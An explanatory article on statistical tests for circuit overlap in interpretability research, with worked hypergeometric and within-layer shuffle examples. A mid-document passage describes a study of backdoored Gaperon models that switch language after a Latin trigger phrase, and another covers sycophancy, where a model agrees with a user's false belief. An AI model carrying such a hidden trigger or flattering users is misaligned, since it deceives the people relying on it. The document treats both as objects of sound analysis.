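# Permutation tests, bootstrap intervals and chi-square tests for circuit similarity in neural networks

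## What is being compared when two circuits are called similar?

A circuit is a small part of a neural network's computational graph that researchers consider responsible for one behaviour, such as adding two numbers or repeating a word from earlier in a text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's outputs by the steps of its internal computation, often report that two tasks use largely the same circuit or that circuits for one kind of prompt resemble one another. These claims usually rest on the overlap between two sets, one for each circuit. Two sets can overlap simply because both are large, or because both include a few components that take part in almost everything the model does. Permutation tests, bootstrap intervals and chi-square tests help researchers judge whether the overlap is more than such causes would produce. To use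 these methods sensibly, researchers need to know what the sets contain and how their members were selected.

### From a model to a set of elements

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP block, which transforms the information at each position separately. The MLP block consists of many simple units called neurons. Every head and MLP block reads from a running sum called the residual stream and adds its output to it, so a head in layer 2 can directly influence a head in layer 9. The model's computational graph has a node for each head and MLP block and an edge for each possible direct influence.

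These graphs are large even for small models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) covers five Pythia models. The smallest has six layers, each with eight attention heads and an MLP block, which makes 54 components, and its graph has 1,324 edges. The largest model's graph has 80,581 edges. The number of units depends at least as much on the unit of analysis as on the size of the model. The models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 components, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

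Circuit discovery usually starts with a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which differs just enough to remove the behaviour or change the right answer. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, replaces one component's activation with its value from the corrupted prompt, and records how far the output moves. Doing this for every component or edge takes a lot of compute, so many studies use gradient approximations such as EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which score all of them together. The researcher still has to choose a cutoff score for including an element in the circuit.

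One way to decide which edges belong to a circuit is to set a threshold. ACDC, an algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, removes an edge whenever doing so changes the model's output distribution by less than the threshold. At the thresholds that Bayat Makou and colleagues selected, the circuits contained from 2.6% of the edges in the largest model to 32.9% in the smallest. Moving one step up or down their grid of thresholds changed circuit size by a factor of two or three.

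The other common option is to keep the top K elements. Li and Subramani keep the top K per cent of components for each prompt, with K between 1 and 30, and define a task's circuit as the components that appear in at least a proportion P of the per-prompt circuits. A fixed K makes the per-prompt circuits easier to compare because they are all the same size, but prompts may not all need that many components. It also requires a rule for breaking ties, which can change the result substantially. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, took the ten top-scoring attention heads from each of two versions of one transformer, an ordinary one and one with 75% of its weights held at zero. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the overlap was 0.666. But many heads had equal scores, and the selection rule broke ties by the order in which the heads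 were listed, which tends to put the same heads in both sets. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028.

Heads and MLP blocks are coarse units, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so many recent circuits consist of features instead. Features are directions in a model's activations, learned by auxiliary networks. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one place in the model as a combination of a few features from a large set. A transcoder uses such features to predict an MLP block's output from its input. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) note in *circuit-tracer* that the set often has at least 32 times as many features as the activation has dimensions.

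Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, assemble features into an attribution graph, which describes how a model produced one output on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the candidate outputs, and error terms for what the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Its edges are the linear effects of one node on another. A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so they prune it to the parts that most influence the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.

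All these procedures select a list of elements from a pool of candidates. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) represents the list as a binary mask, with a one or zero for each candidate. Comparing two masks entry by entry makes sense only when both refer to the same pool. Features from two separately trained dictionaries come from different pools, so they must be matched first.

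### Measures of similarity

Suppose a model has just ten components, a to j, and that a discovery method has ranked them by importance for two behaviours.

| Component | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i | j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank, behaviour 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Rank, behaviour 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 9 |

Let circuit A be the top three components for behaviour 1, {a, b, c}, and circuit B the top six for behaviour 2, {a, b, d, e, g, h}. They share two components, a and b, and together contain seven distinct components.

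The Jaccard index is the number of shared elements divided by the number of elements in either set, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which here is 2/7, or 0.29. Some papers call it intersection over union (IoU). It runs from 0 for disjoint sets to 1 for identical ones.

Intersection over minimum (IoM) divides the same two shared elements by the size of the smaller circuit, giving 2/3, or 0.67. It equals 1 when one circuit lies entirely inside the other.

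The shared fraction divides the overlap between two circuits by the size of one of them, so it depends on which circuit is chosen. For example, two thirds of circuit A may lie in circuit B while only a third of B lies in A. Li and Subramani use a measure of this kind called Reuse@P, which is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the circuit for the task as a whole. With K at 10%, P at 50% and EAP-IG scores, the median Reuse@P was 88.6% for circuits made of components and 3.9% for circuits made of neurons.

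Rank correlation needs no cut and compares the two orderings of all the components. Spearman's coefficient is 1 when the orders agree exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. If there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of components and d is the difference between a component's two ranks. The squared differences in the table add up to 68, so the coefficient is 1 − 408/990, or 0.59. Its weakness is that the order of the unimportant components counts as much as the order of the important ones. In a model with a thousand components of which fifty matter, the coefficient would mostly reflect the ordering of the other 950.

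Set measures have the opposite problem, because they depend heavily on the cutoff. If both circuits in the example keep three components, they share only a, and the Jaccard index is 1/5, or 0.20. If both keep six, they share four out of eight, and the index rises to 0.50, even though the rankings have not changed. Part of this rise is due to chance, since larger random selections would also overlap more. Reporting a set measure and a rank correlation together is therefore useful, as Li and Subramani do when they compare EAP-IG with a second scoring method, RelP. On the same prompts, the two methods' component scores had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.36, and the resulting circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23.

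Unequal sizes distort the Jaccard index, which cannot exceed the ratio of the smaller size to the larger, because the intersection is at most as large as the smaller set and the union at least as large as the larger one. A circuit of ten elements wholly inside a circuit of forty scores only 10/40, or 0.25. Two circuits of forty elements that share sixteen also score 0.25 (16/64). IoM, which divides the intersection by the size of the smaller circuit, distinguishes the two cases, at 1.00 and 0.40, but it favours large circuits, since a big enough circuit will contain much of any other. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers trained to recover formulas from data, met a version of this problem when circuits from one patching method overlapped more than circuits from another, which it attributes to the larger size of the circuits that overlapped more.

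How similar two circuits appear can depend heavily on the measure, as the string-editing circuits of Mondorf and colleagues show. They trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters on ten operations, including copying a string, reversing it, swapping its first and last symbols, and prepending (placing a second string before the first). For each operation they then learned a mask over individual activations, with a penalty that favored small masks. The copy circuit kept 13% of the activations and the prepend circuit 39%. The Jaccard index of this pair is 0.18, the joint lowest of all 45 pairs. Its IoM, however, is 0.52, slightly above the average, which means that about half of the copy circuit lies inside the prepend circuit.

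The measures can also disagree about which pair of circuits is more similar. Copy has a higher Jaccard index with remove_second, an operation that discards the second of two strings, than with prepend (0.27 against 0.18), but a lower IoM (0.45 against 0.52). The remove_second circuit keeps only 16% of the activations, so the cap on the Jaccard index hardly affects its comparison with copy.

Mondorf and colleagues conclude from the overlaps that the copy circuit is "largely embedded" in the others. That seems too strong for IoM values between 0.42 and 0.57, especially because a circuit with 39% of all activations would also contain about 39% of a random selection. Circuit size also depended partly on the settings. The copy mask grew from 2.2% of the activations to 29.8% as they weakened the penalty. The pairs with the most overlap also did not behave most alike. Reverse and swap have the highest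 Jaccard index among the six operations on a single string, 0.42, but the reverse circuit on its own gets 1% of swap problems right.

The same Jaccard index can be high for one comparison and low for another. Li and Subramani found a mean of 0.56 between the EAP-IG component circuits of different tasks, but values near zero for nearly every pair of tasks when the elements were neurons. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compares attribution graphs for the concepts of truthfulness and reasoning, and reports an average index below 0.07 whichever layers are compared. These comparisons differ in unit, circuit size and pool of possible elements, so each needs its own baseline.

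### Three claims that need different tests

Papers on circuit similarity make at least three kinds of claim, and support for one is not support for the others.

Often the claim is that two circuits share elements. For example, Li and Subramani cite the finding by Merullo and colleagues (2024) that the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium share 78% of their attention heads. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of language models that grade text, measures the overlap between the top 200 elements that different discovery methods select for one task. It then compares each overlap with the 99th percentile from a permutation procedure. In both cases, the data are two sets of elements and the pool they came from.

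Showing that circuits group by category requires many circuits, each labeled with its category. Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether a copying task recruits different circuits for rare and common words. For each model, they extracted three circuits under each of five conditions (four bands of word frequency and a mixed control). The 15 circuits make 105 pairs, 15 from the same condition and 90 from different ones. A natural statistic is the within-between gap, which is the mean similarity of same-category pairs minus the mean similarity of different-category pairs. If all the circuits share a large core regardless of category, the gap can be zero even though overlap is high. The gap can also be clearly positive when overlap is low everywhere.

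Claims about layer distribution compare how many elements each circuit has in each layer, regardless of which elements they are. Li and Subramani, for instance, report that EAP-IG circuits draw more on early layers than RelP circuits do. Two circuits can have the same number of heads in every layer and still share none. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) measures overlap separately for early, middle and late layers, but this still compares shared elements and does not test the layer distributions.

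| Claim | Data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Two circuits share elements | Two sets and their common pool | Observed overlap against the overlap of randomly drawn sets |
| Circuits group by category | Many circuits, each with a category label | Within-between gap against the gaps after shuffling the labels |
| Two circuits have the same layer distribution | Number of elements per layer in each circuit | Chi-square test on the table of counts, or a permutation version of it |

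A null hypothesis states that the claimed effect is absent, for example that a circuit's category is unrelated to which components it contains. A null model is a procedure for generating data as if the null hypothesis were true, such as drawing circuits at random from the pool. When a test compares layer distributions, the null hypothesis is that the two circuits have the same distribution. A low p-value is therefore evidence against similarity, while a high one may only mean that the circuits are too small to reveal a difference.

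The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. An effect size measures how large the similarity is, for example a within-between gap of 0.08 or an overlap three times the chance level. With enough data, a negligible effect can have a very small p-value, so a report needs both. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies, and its width shows how precisely the study measured the effect.

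*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* measures the similarity of feature sets, using five differently worded prompts for each of 97 entities. It reports the mean Jaccard index in each of four subject areas as the effect size, along with an interval from 5,000 bootstrap resamples and p-values below 0.001 from 2,000 permutations.

Tests that shuffle labels also assume exchangeability, which means that if the null hypothesis were true, swapping the labels would not change the probability of the data. Suppose a team extracted all its arithmetic circuits with ACDC and all its grammar circuits with EAP-IG. The two methods select different elements, so the labels would not be exchangeable even if arithmetic and grammar used identical components, and a small p-value might reflect only the choice of method.

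## How much overlap would random selection produce?

The simplest baseline for overlap is the uniform null, which treats each circuit as a random draw from all the components, with every component equally likely to be picked. It ignores any preference of circuits for particular layers, so it is easy to exceed. But it gives exact probabilities using only the sizes of the two circuits and the total number of components.

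### The distribution of the number shared

Let the pool contain N components, and let circuits A and B contain n and m of them. Hold A fixed and draw B at random. There are C(N, m) possible draws, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. For B to share exactly x components with A, it must contain x of the n components in A, which can happen in C(n, x) ways. Its other m − x components must come from the N − n outside A, which can happen in C(N − n, m − x) ways. All draws are equally likely, so the probability of sharing exactly x is

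P(X = x) = C(n, x) · C(N − n, m − x) / C(N, m)

This is the hypergeometric distribution. Its formula depends on the size of A but not on which components A contains, so A does not have to be random as long as B is drawn at random with respect to A.

Each of the n components in A has a probability of m/N of also being in B, so the expected number shared is nm/N. The p-value is the sum of P(X = x) from the observed overlap up to the size of the smaller circuit. The test is one-sided because the claim is that the circuits share more components than chance would produce.

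The ten-component example in the previous section is small enough to check by counting. Circuit A had three components, circuit B had six, and they shared two. The expected overlap under random selection is 3 × 6 / 10, or 1.8. There are 210 ways to choose six components out of ten, of which 105 include exactly two members of A and 35 include all three. The p-value is therefore 140/210, or 0.67. The Jaccard index of 0.29 and the IoM of 0.67 are about what two random sets of those sizes would give.

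### Two circuits of ten heads in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, a language model that many circuit studies use, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, or 144 heads. If two circuits of ten heads each were chosen at random, they would share an average of 10 × 10 / 144, or about 0.69 heads.

To get the p-value by hand, start with the probability of no overlap. All ten heads of B must then come from the 134 outside A, which has probability 134/144 × 133/143 × … × 125/135, or 0.475. Each later probability follows from the one before it:

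P(x + 1) = P(x) · (10 − x)² / ((x + 1)(125 + x))

| Heads shared | Probability of exactly this many | p-value (this many or more) | Jaccard index | Overlap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.475 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.380 | 0.525 | 0.05 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.122 | 0.145 | 0.11 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.18 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.25 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.33 | 7.2 |

Three shared heads give a Jaccard index of 3/17, or 0.18, and a p-value of 0.023. Two shared heads are nearly three times the expected number, but random circuits would share at least two about one time in seven. The p-value moves in large steps because the overlap is a whole number. A researcher who requires p below 0.05 therefore needs at least three shared heads, which random circuits would have 2.3% of the time rather than 5%.

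SciPy's survival function for this distribution returns the probability of exceeding the number supplied, so the p-value for three shared heads requires an input of two. Entering three instead is an easy mistake that gives 0.0021 and understates the p-value by a factor of ten.

N should count every component the discovery procedure could have selected and no others. If the procedure also scored GPT-2 small's 12 MLP blocks, N is 156. Including components that could not have been selected makes any overlap look more surprising. With N = 500, the same three shared heads would have a p-value of 0.0006.

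### The chance Jaccard index

Papers usually report the Jaccard index, so it helps to have a chance value for that as well. For two circuits of equal size k, the expected overlap is k²/N. Putting this into the index gives

(k²/N) / (2k − k²/N) = k / (2N − k)

For ten heads out of 144, this is 10/278, or 0.036. For unequal sizes n and m, the same step gives nm / (N(n + m) − nm).

This is an approximation because it takes the index of the average overlap, whereas the expected index is the average of the index over all possible overlaps. The index rises faster than linearly with the number of shared components, since each additional shared component adds one to the intersection and removes one from the union. Occasional draws with a high overlap therefore pull the expected index above the approximation. Weighting the indices in the table by their probabilities gives an exact expected value of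 0.0377, so the approximation is about 5% too low here. The gap shrinks when the expected overlap is large, because the number of shared components then varies little relative to its mean.

If each circuit contains a fraction f of the pool, the approximation simplifies to f/(2 − f), whatever the size of the model.

| Share of the pool in each circuit | Approximate chance Jaccard index | Largest possible overlap ratio |
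|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 100 |
| 5% | 0.026 | 20 |
| 10% | 0.053 | 10 |
| 25% | 0.14 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 2 |

An index of 0.14 is therefore strong evidence of more overlap than chance would produce if each circuit holds 1% of a large pool, but it is no evidence of this if each holds a quarter of the pool.

### Published uses of the test

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) applied the hypergeometric test to circuits in GPT-2 small. For each task, they took the smallest circuit they found that kept at least 85% of the model's performance. They then compared the circuits' nodes and edges and marked which overlaps reached p < 0.01. The node indices were all around 0.25 or higher. The edge indices were often only 0.05 to 0.15, although variants of a number-comparison task reached 0.4.

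Edge overlap can be stronger evidence of similarity than node overlap, even when its index is lower. The model has 32,491 edges, and the circuits for two of the tasks contain 300 each. Two random circuits of that size would share 2.8 edges on average, giving an index of about 0.005. An index of 0.05 would require 29 shared edges, ten times the expected number. But chance alone would give a node index of 0.25 if each circuit included 40% of the nodes.

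Some of the excess overlap in the edge test may come from the search procedure. Hanna and colleagues built their circuits backwards from the output, adding only edges that lead into a component already in the circuit. Three hundred edges drawn at random would almost never form such a connected circuit, so the uniform null compares real circuits with sets that the search could not have returned.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) later made a larger comparison in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* to find out whether language models keep formal skills, such as making a verb agree with its subject, separate from functional ones, such as recalling facts or keeping track of objects in a story. They extracted circuits for ten tasks in five models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over models, the circuits contained between 0.71% and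 3.00% of the edges, and the median Jaccard index between tasks was 0.11.

Two random circuits at the top of that size range would have an index of about 0.015, and two at the bottom about 0.004. Unsurprisingly, then, nearly all the overlaps were significantly above chance, although the paper cautions that this depends on how one models a random circuit. Because almost every pair was above chance, testing each pair against chance could not show whether the groups differed, so it did little to answer the original question of whether formal skills have their own shared circuitry. If they did, formal tasks should overlap much more with each other than with functional tasks. The median index was 0.15 between formal tasks, 0.11 between functional tasks and 0.11 across the two groups.

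The same study repeated the comparison with circuits made of nodes, which contained about 25% of the model on average. The chance index at that size is 0.14, which is higher than the median for edges. Using the edge baseline for the node results would therefore make random overlap look like a large effect.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used the test to investigate backdoors, which are hidden responses to a particular input, trained into a model. They studied three Gaperon models, with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, that the developers had trained to switch from English to French or German after a certain sequence of three Latin words. They asked whether this trigger works through heads that already handle the output language.

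They found both sets of heads by activation patching. For the trigger heads, they put each head's average activation from prompts with the real trigger into runs with a fake one. For the language heads, they put averages from French or German contexts into runs on English ones. They kept the top ten heads from each procedure because at most ten stood out. The Jaccard index between trigger heads and language heads for the same language ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models, or three to six shared heads out of ten.

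They report an expected index below 0.01 and a p-value below 10⁻⁶ for five shared heads. With ten heads per set, that expected index implies a pool of roughly 500 heads or more. At 500, the p-value for five shared heads is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, consistent with their figure, and even the smallest overlap, three heads, has a p-value of 0.0006. Uniform random selection is therefore a poor explanation for any of these results. But the uniform null is probably too easy to reject, because many of the strongest heads lie in the upper layers.

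The French trigger heads also overlap with the German language heads, and the heads for different languages overlap with one another. This is better explained by a trigger that uses general heads for choosing the output language than by one that uses a separate French circuit.

Calculating the number of shared elements from a published Jaccard index can also introduce a rounding error. For two sets of n elements with Jaccard index J, the number shared is 2nJ/(1 + J). Lasnier and colleagues round this down to a whole number, which is safe if J is exact. But if two sets of ten heads share five, J is 1/3, which a paper may print as 0.33. The formula then gives 4.96, which rounds down to four. In a pool of 500 heads, this error raises the p-value from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁵. Rounding to the nearest whole number is safer when working from printed figures.

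### Overlap ratios across models

The overlap ratio divides the observed number of shared components by the number expected from random selection. It is easy to read within one comparison, but ratios from different models are not on the same scale. Two circuits of K components, in a model with N components, can share at most K, and the expected number is K²/N. The ratio therefore cannot exceed N/K, a limit that depends on the sizes of the circuits and the model.

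This matters most when circuits grow more slowly than the model. Suppose K is the square root of N. The expected overlap is then 1 in a model of any size, so the overlap ratio equals the number of shared components and can be at most K. K would be 12 in GPT-2 small and 32 in a model with 1,024 heads. If the circuits share half their heads in each model, the Jaccard index is 0.33 in both, but the overlap ratio is 6 in the small model and 16 in the large one. A plot of overlap ratio against model size would make circuits look more similar in the larger model, even though they share the same proportion of their heads.

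Ratios also become unstable when the expected number is near or below 1. In the ten-head example, each additional shared head raises the ratio by 1.44.

One alternative is to ask how far the overlap has moved from its chance value towards its maximum:

(observed − expected) / (largest possible − expected)

This score is 0 at the chance level and 1 when the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger. For circuits of equal size, it equals Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters. In the example with half the heads shared, it is 0.45 for GPT-2 small and 0.48 for the larger model, both much closer to the intuitive answer.

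The two corrections can give different results on real data. In *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) extracted circuits of individual parameters from GPT-2, using datasets on grammar, word categories and behaviours such as risk aversion. Some circuits held 5% of the parameters and others 50%. As a check, they compared real 5% circuits with randomly chosen ones and found that the shared fraction stayed within 0.03 percentage points of the expected 5%.

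| Circuit size | Fraction shared between datasets | Fraction expected by chance | Overlap ratio | Share of the possible excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of parameters | 13–18% | 5% | 2.6–3.6 | 0.08–0.14 |
| 50% of parameters | 58–61% | 50% | about 1.2 | 0.16–0.22 |

The small circuits are more similar by overlap ratio, but the large ones are more similar by share of the possible excess. Neither ranking is wrong. A ratio of 1.2 sounds weak, but the ratio cannot exceed 2 when a circuit contains 50% of the components. It is sensible to publish N, both circuit sizes and the number of shared components so that readers can calculate either measure.

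### When a tiny index exceeds chance

Feature circuits raise the opposite problem, because their pools are so large that even a very low index can be far above chance. For example, the truthfulness and reasoning graphs in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* have an average index below 0.07, and the paper concludes that the two concepts use largely disjoint graphs. This is fair as a description of the graphs, since on any one prompt they share fewer than about 40 features, while up to about 460 appear only in the reasoning graph and up to about 250 only in the truthfulness graph.

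The paper gives no chance baseline for this comparison, but its figures allow a rough one. At the upper values, the reasoning graph has 500 features, the truthfulness graph has 290, and they share 40, for an index of 40/750, or 0.053. The feature numbers the paper quotes imply at least 16,000 features in a single layer's dictionary. Even if the whole pool were only that large, two random sets of these sizes would share an average of 500 × 290 / 16,000, or about 9 features, for an index of 0.012. The observed overlap would be more than four times that, with a p-value below 10⁻¹³. If only 20 features were shared, the p-value would still be below 0.001.

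A more realistic pool includes features from many layers. With 16,000 features in each of the 25 layers the study probed, N would be 400,000 and the expected overlap would be 0.36 features. The overlap ratio would then rise from about 4 to about 110, although the two graphs are unchanged.

Both pools are probably too large, however. The two graphs being compared are for the same prompt, and a feature can enter either graph only if it is active on that prompt, so most of the dictionary could not have been selected. The expected overlap would equal the observed one if the pool size were nm divided by the number of shared features, which is 145,000/40, or about 3,600. If about that many features were active on a typical prompt, 40 shared features would be no more than expected by chance. This is quite possible, since the prompts run to as many as 60 tokens and features can be active at every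 layer. To find out, one would have to count the features active on each prompt and use that number as N.

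## What if both circuits favour the same layers or the same busy components?

The uniform null is unrealistic because discovery methods tend to pick certain layers, certain types of component and a few heads that nearly every task uses. Circuits for two unrelated tasks therefore usually overlap more than uniformly drawn circuits would, and a low p-value may show only that both circuits came from the same model and the same method. Stricter null models include these preferences in the random circuits, while control tasks measure them directly.

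### What discovery methods select for almost any task

The preference is clearest for component type. MLP blocks are about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B, but Li and Subramani found that they made up as much as 41% of a circuit. In two Gemma 2 models, they made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. Li and Subramani also found 17 components that appeared in the Llama circuits for all six of their tasks, which range from addition to school science questions. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head was an attention sink, which sent 7.9 times more attention to the marker at the start of the text than to the body of the prompt. The other two attended to the relevant words in every task.

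Some heads are useful for many tasks. Bayat Makou and colleagues examined the heads that appeared in their copying circuits under all five word-frequency conditions. Previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, were over-represented among them, with odds ratios between 3.7 and 14.4. So were induction heads in the three largest models. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, so they are likely to appear in circuits for other tasks that involve repeated text. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reports a similar pattern for contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to reuse material from its prompt. Searches based on different relations returned different sets of heads but repeatedly recovered a strong component that worked across relations.

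Discovery methods can also favour neurons with large activations. Hanna and colleagues point out that some neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as those of others in the same layer. A method that ranks neurons by how much their activations differ between two kinds of text will tend to pick these neurons for almost any contrast.

Circuits do not always overlap more than chance would predict, though. When Sheng and Fu scored weights with an adaptation of EAP-IG and summed the scores for each head, the top ten heads had a mean Jaccard index of 0.00585, compared with 0.00534 for uniform random selection.

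### Shuffling within layers

In the earlier example, two ten-head circuits in GPT-2 small shared three heads, and the p-value was 0.023 with all 144 heads in the pool. If the discovery method only ever selects heads from the last four layers, the pool shrinks to 48 heads and the expected overlap rises from 0.69 to 2.1. The p-value becomes 0.34, so an overlap of three heads is no longer unusual.

Shrinking the pool works only if some layers are ruled out completely. More often a method prefers some layers to others, and a layer-stratified null can allow for that. It fixes the number of heads that each circuit has in each layer and leaves to chance only which heads they are. The test takes five steps:

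1. Count how many of circuit B's heads lie in each layer.
2. In each layer, draw that many heads at random from all the heads in the layer. Together these make a random version of B.
3. Count the heads that this random version shares with the real circuit A.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000.
5. Count the repetitions with at least as much overlap as the real circuits have, add one, and divide by the number of repetitions plus one. The result is the p-value.

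The added one counts the real circuit, which is itself a possible arrangement, and prevents a p-value of zero. As with the uniform null, only one of the two circuits needs to be random.

Suppose that the two circuits have these numbers of heads in the last four layers:

| Layer | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit A | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Circuit B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Each layer has 12 heads, so the expected overlap in a layer is the product of the two circuits' head counts there, divided by 12. The sum over the four layers is 28/12, or 2.33. For two circuits, one can also get exact p-values without simulation. Draws in different layers are independent, so one can apply the hypergeometric formula in each layer and combine the resulting distributions.

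| Heads shared | p-value, all 144 heads | p-value, same 48 heads | p-value, shuffled within layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.145 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.023 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.0021 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.022 | 0.035 |

The last column is higher than the one before it because both circuits also favour layers 10 and 11 over 9 and 12. Under either of the stricter nulls, the circuits would need to share five heads rather than three for p to fall below 0.05.

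### The sycophancy-lying study

A language model is sycophantic when it agrees with a user's mistaken belief. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) asked whether the heads that respond to a user's mistake also respond to a false statement presented without a user's opinion. In the sycophancy prompts, a user proposes a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. In the other prompts, which Pandey calls factual lying, the model judges whether a statement is true or false. The two sets use different questions, so an overlap in heads cannot arise merely because the prompts mention the same facts.

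Pandey scored each head by the length of the vector difference between its average outputs on the right and wrong versions of a prompt. For each task he kept the top K heads, where K was the square root of the number of heads, rounded up. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so K was 15, and the two tasks shared 13 of their top heads. Under the uniform null, the expected overlap is 1.08 heads. Across the twelve main models, the tasks shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads, with a median of 67%.

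He then ran 10,000 within-layer shuffles on eight models, including Gemma-2-2B. All eight had p below 0.0001, the lowest bound that 10,000 shuffles can give. A shared preference for certain layers therefore does not explain the overlap in these models.

The effect size against the stricter null is less clear, because the published overlap ratios, such as 12.0 for Gemma-2-2B, divide by the uniform expectation. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers of eight heads. If both sets of 15 heads were spread evenly over the same five layers, three to a layer, within-layer shuffling would give an average overlap of 5.6, and the ratio would drop from 12 to 2.3. Thirteen shared heads would still have a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The average overlap in the shuffled data is therefore worth reporting next to the p-value.

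Phi-4, which had the lowest shared fraction (16 of 40 heads), is also not among the eight models. Pandey describes the eight as those he had the resources to permute, which is puzzling because the shuffles need only the two lists of heads, not more model runs. The eight include the three largest models.

The uniform null can mislead when both circuits favour the same layer, as in Gemma-3-27B, a model outside the main panel. Heads in its first layer have outputs about 100 times as large as those in other layers, so they dominate any ranking by output size. The two tasks shared eight of their top 15 heads, 70.5 times the uniform expectation, with p below 10⁻¹⁵. However, the top heads wrote in unrelated directions for the two tasks, with an average cosine similarity of 0.06 (1 would mean the same direction). Pandey therefore excluded the model from the analysis of individual heads. If both top-15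 lists came entirely from the first layer, which has 32 heads, random selection within that layer would give an average overlap of seven heads, and eight shared heads would have a p-value of 0.37.

### Matching on component type and output size

The same shuffle works with groups other than layers, such as component type. Each random circuit then gets as many heads and as many MLP blocks as the real circuit has. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads and 28 MLP blocks. Under the uniform null, two circuits of 70 components share seven on average, for a Jaccard index of about 0.05. If both circuits contain all 28 blocks and 42 heads, and type is held fixed, they always share the 28 blocks and share 2.6 heads on average, for an index of about 0.28. Most of an apparently large overlap could therefore come from the blocks alone.

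Li and Subramani match their random controls on size and type, but they use them to check that removing the real circuit from the model does more damage than removing the control components. A control for an ablation experiment serves as a null for overlap only if someone also counts how much the control sets overlap.

Pandey's norm-matched controls have the same limitation. He chose random heads whose output weights had the same norm (overall size) as those of the shared heads. He then set each group's output to zero and measured how much the model's relative scores for two answers changed.

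| Model | Shift from shared heads | Shift from norm-matched heads | Shift from random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.91 | +0.61 | +0.22 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.45 | +0.31 | +0.01 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +8.47 | +2.98 | +0.73 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.60 | +0.17 | +0.03 |

In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.3-70B, the shared heads clearly matter for more than their size. In Mistral-7B, the norm-matched heads produced a shift about two thirds as large as the shared heads did, so much of that effect may come from removing heads with large weights. These figures don't measure how many heads the two tasks would share if both simply favoured large ones. One could estimate that by sorting all the heads by output size, dividing them into bins, and shuffling circuit membership within each bin.

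*Rewired or Gated?* (2026), which compares circuits in models before and after instruction tuning, uses a stricter random baseline for ablation than for overlap. It draws random heads for ablation from the upper half of the layers, where the selected heads lie, but its overlap test draws from every layer. The mismatch probably does not matter here, because the p-values for sets of ten heads are at most 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, and halving the pool would raise them by a factor of roughly a thousand at most. It could easily change the conclusion if the circuits shared only three or four heads.

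A null can also use weights instead of groups. Sheng and Fu compare the overlap between bundles of edges with a random baseline in which the scores affect how likely each bundle is to be drawn. This avoids an arbitrary choice of bins. But if the weights come from the two circuits being compared, the random circuits will already contain some of the similarity the test is meant to detect. Weights measured on ordinary text or on other tasks avoid this problem.

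### Holding busy components fixed

Layer, type and size may not explain why some heads appear in every circuit. Suppose 20 ten-head circuits from GPT-2 small all contain the same four heads. Even if the other six heads in each circuit are random, two circuits will share 4.26 heads on average. The uniform null predicts only 0.69, so a test against it would reject chance for every pair.

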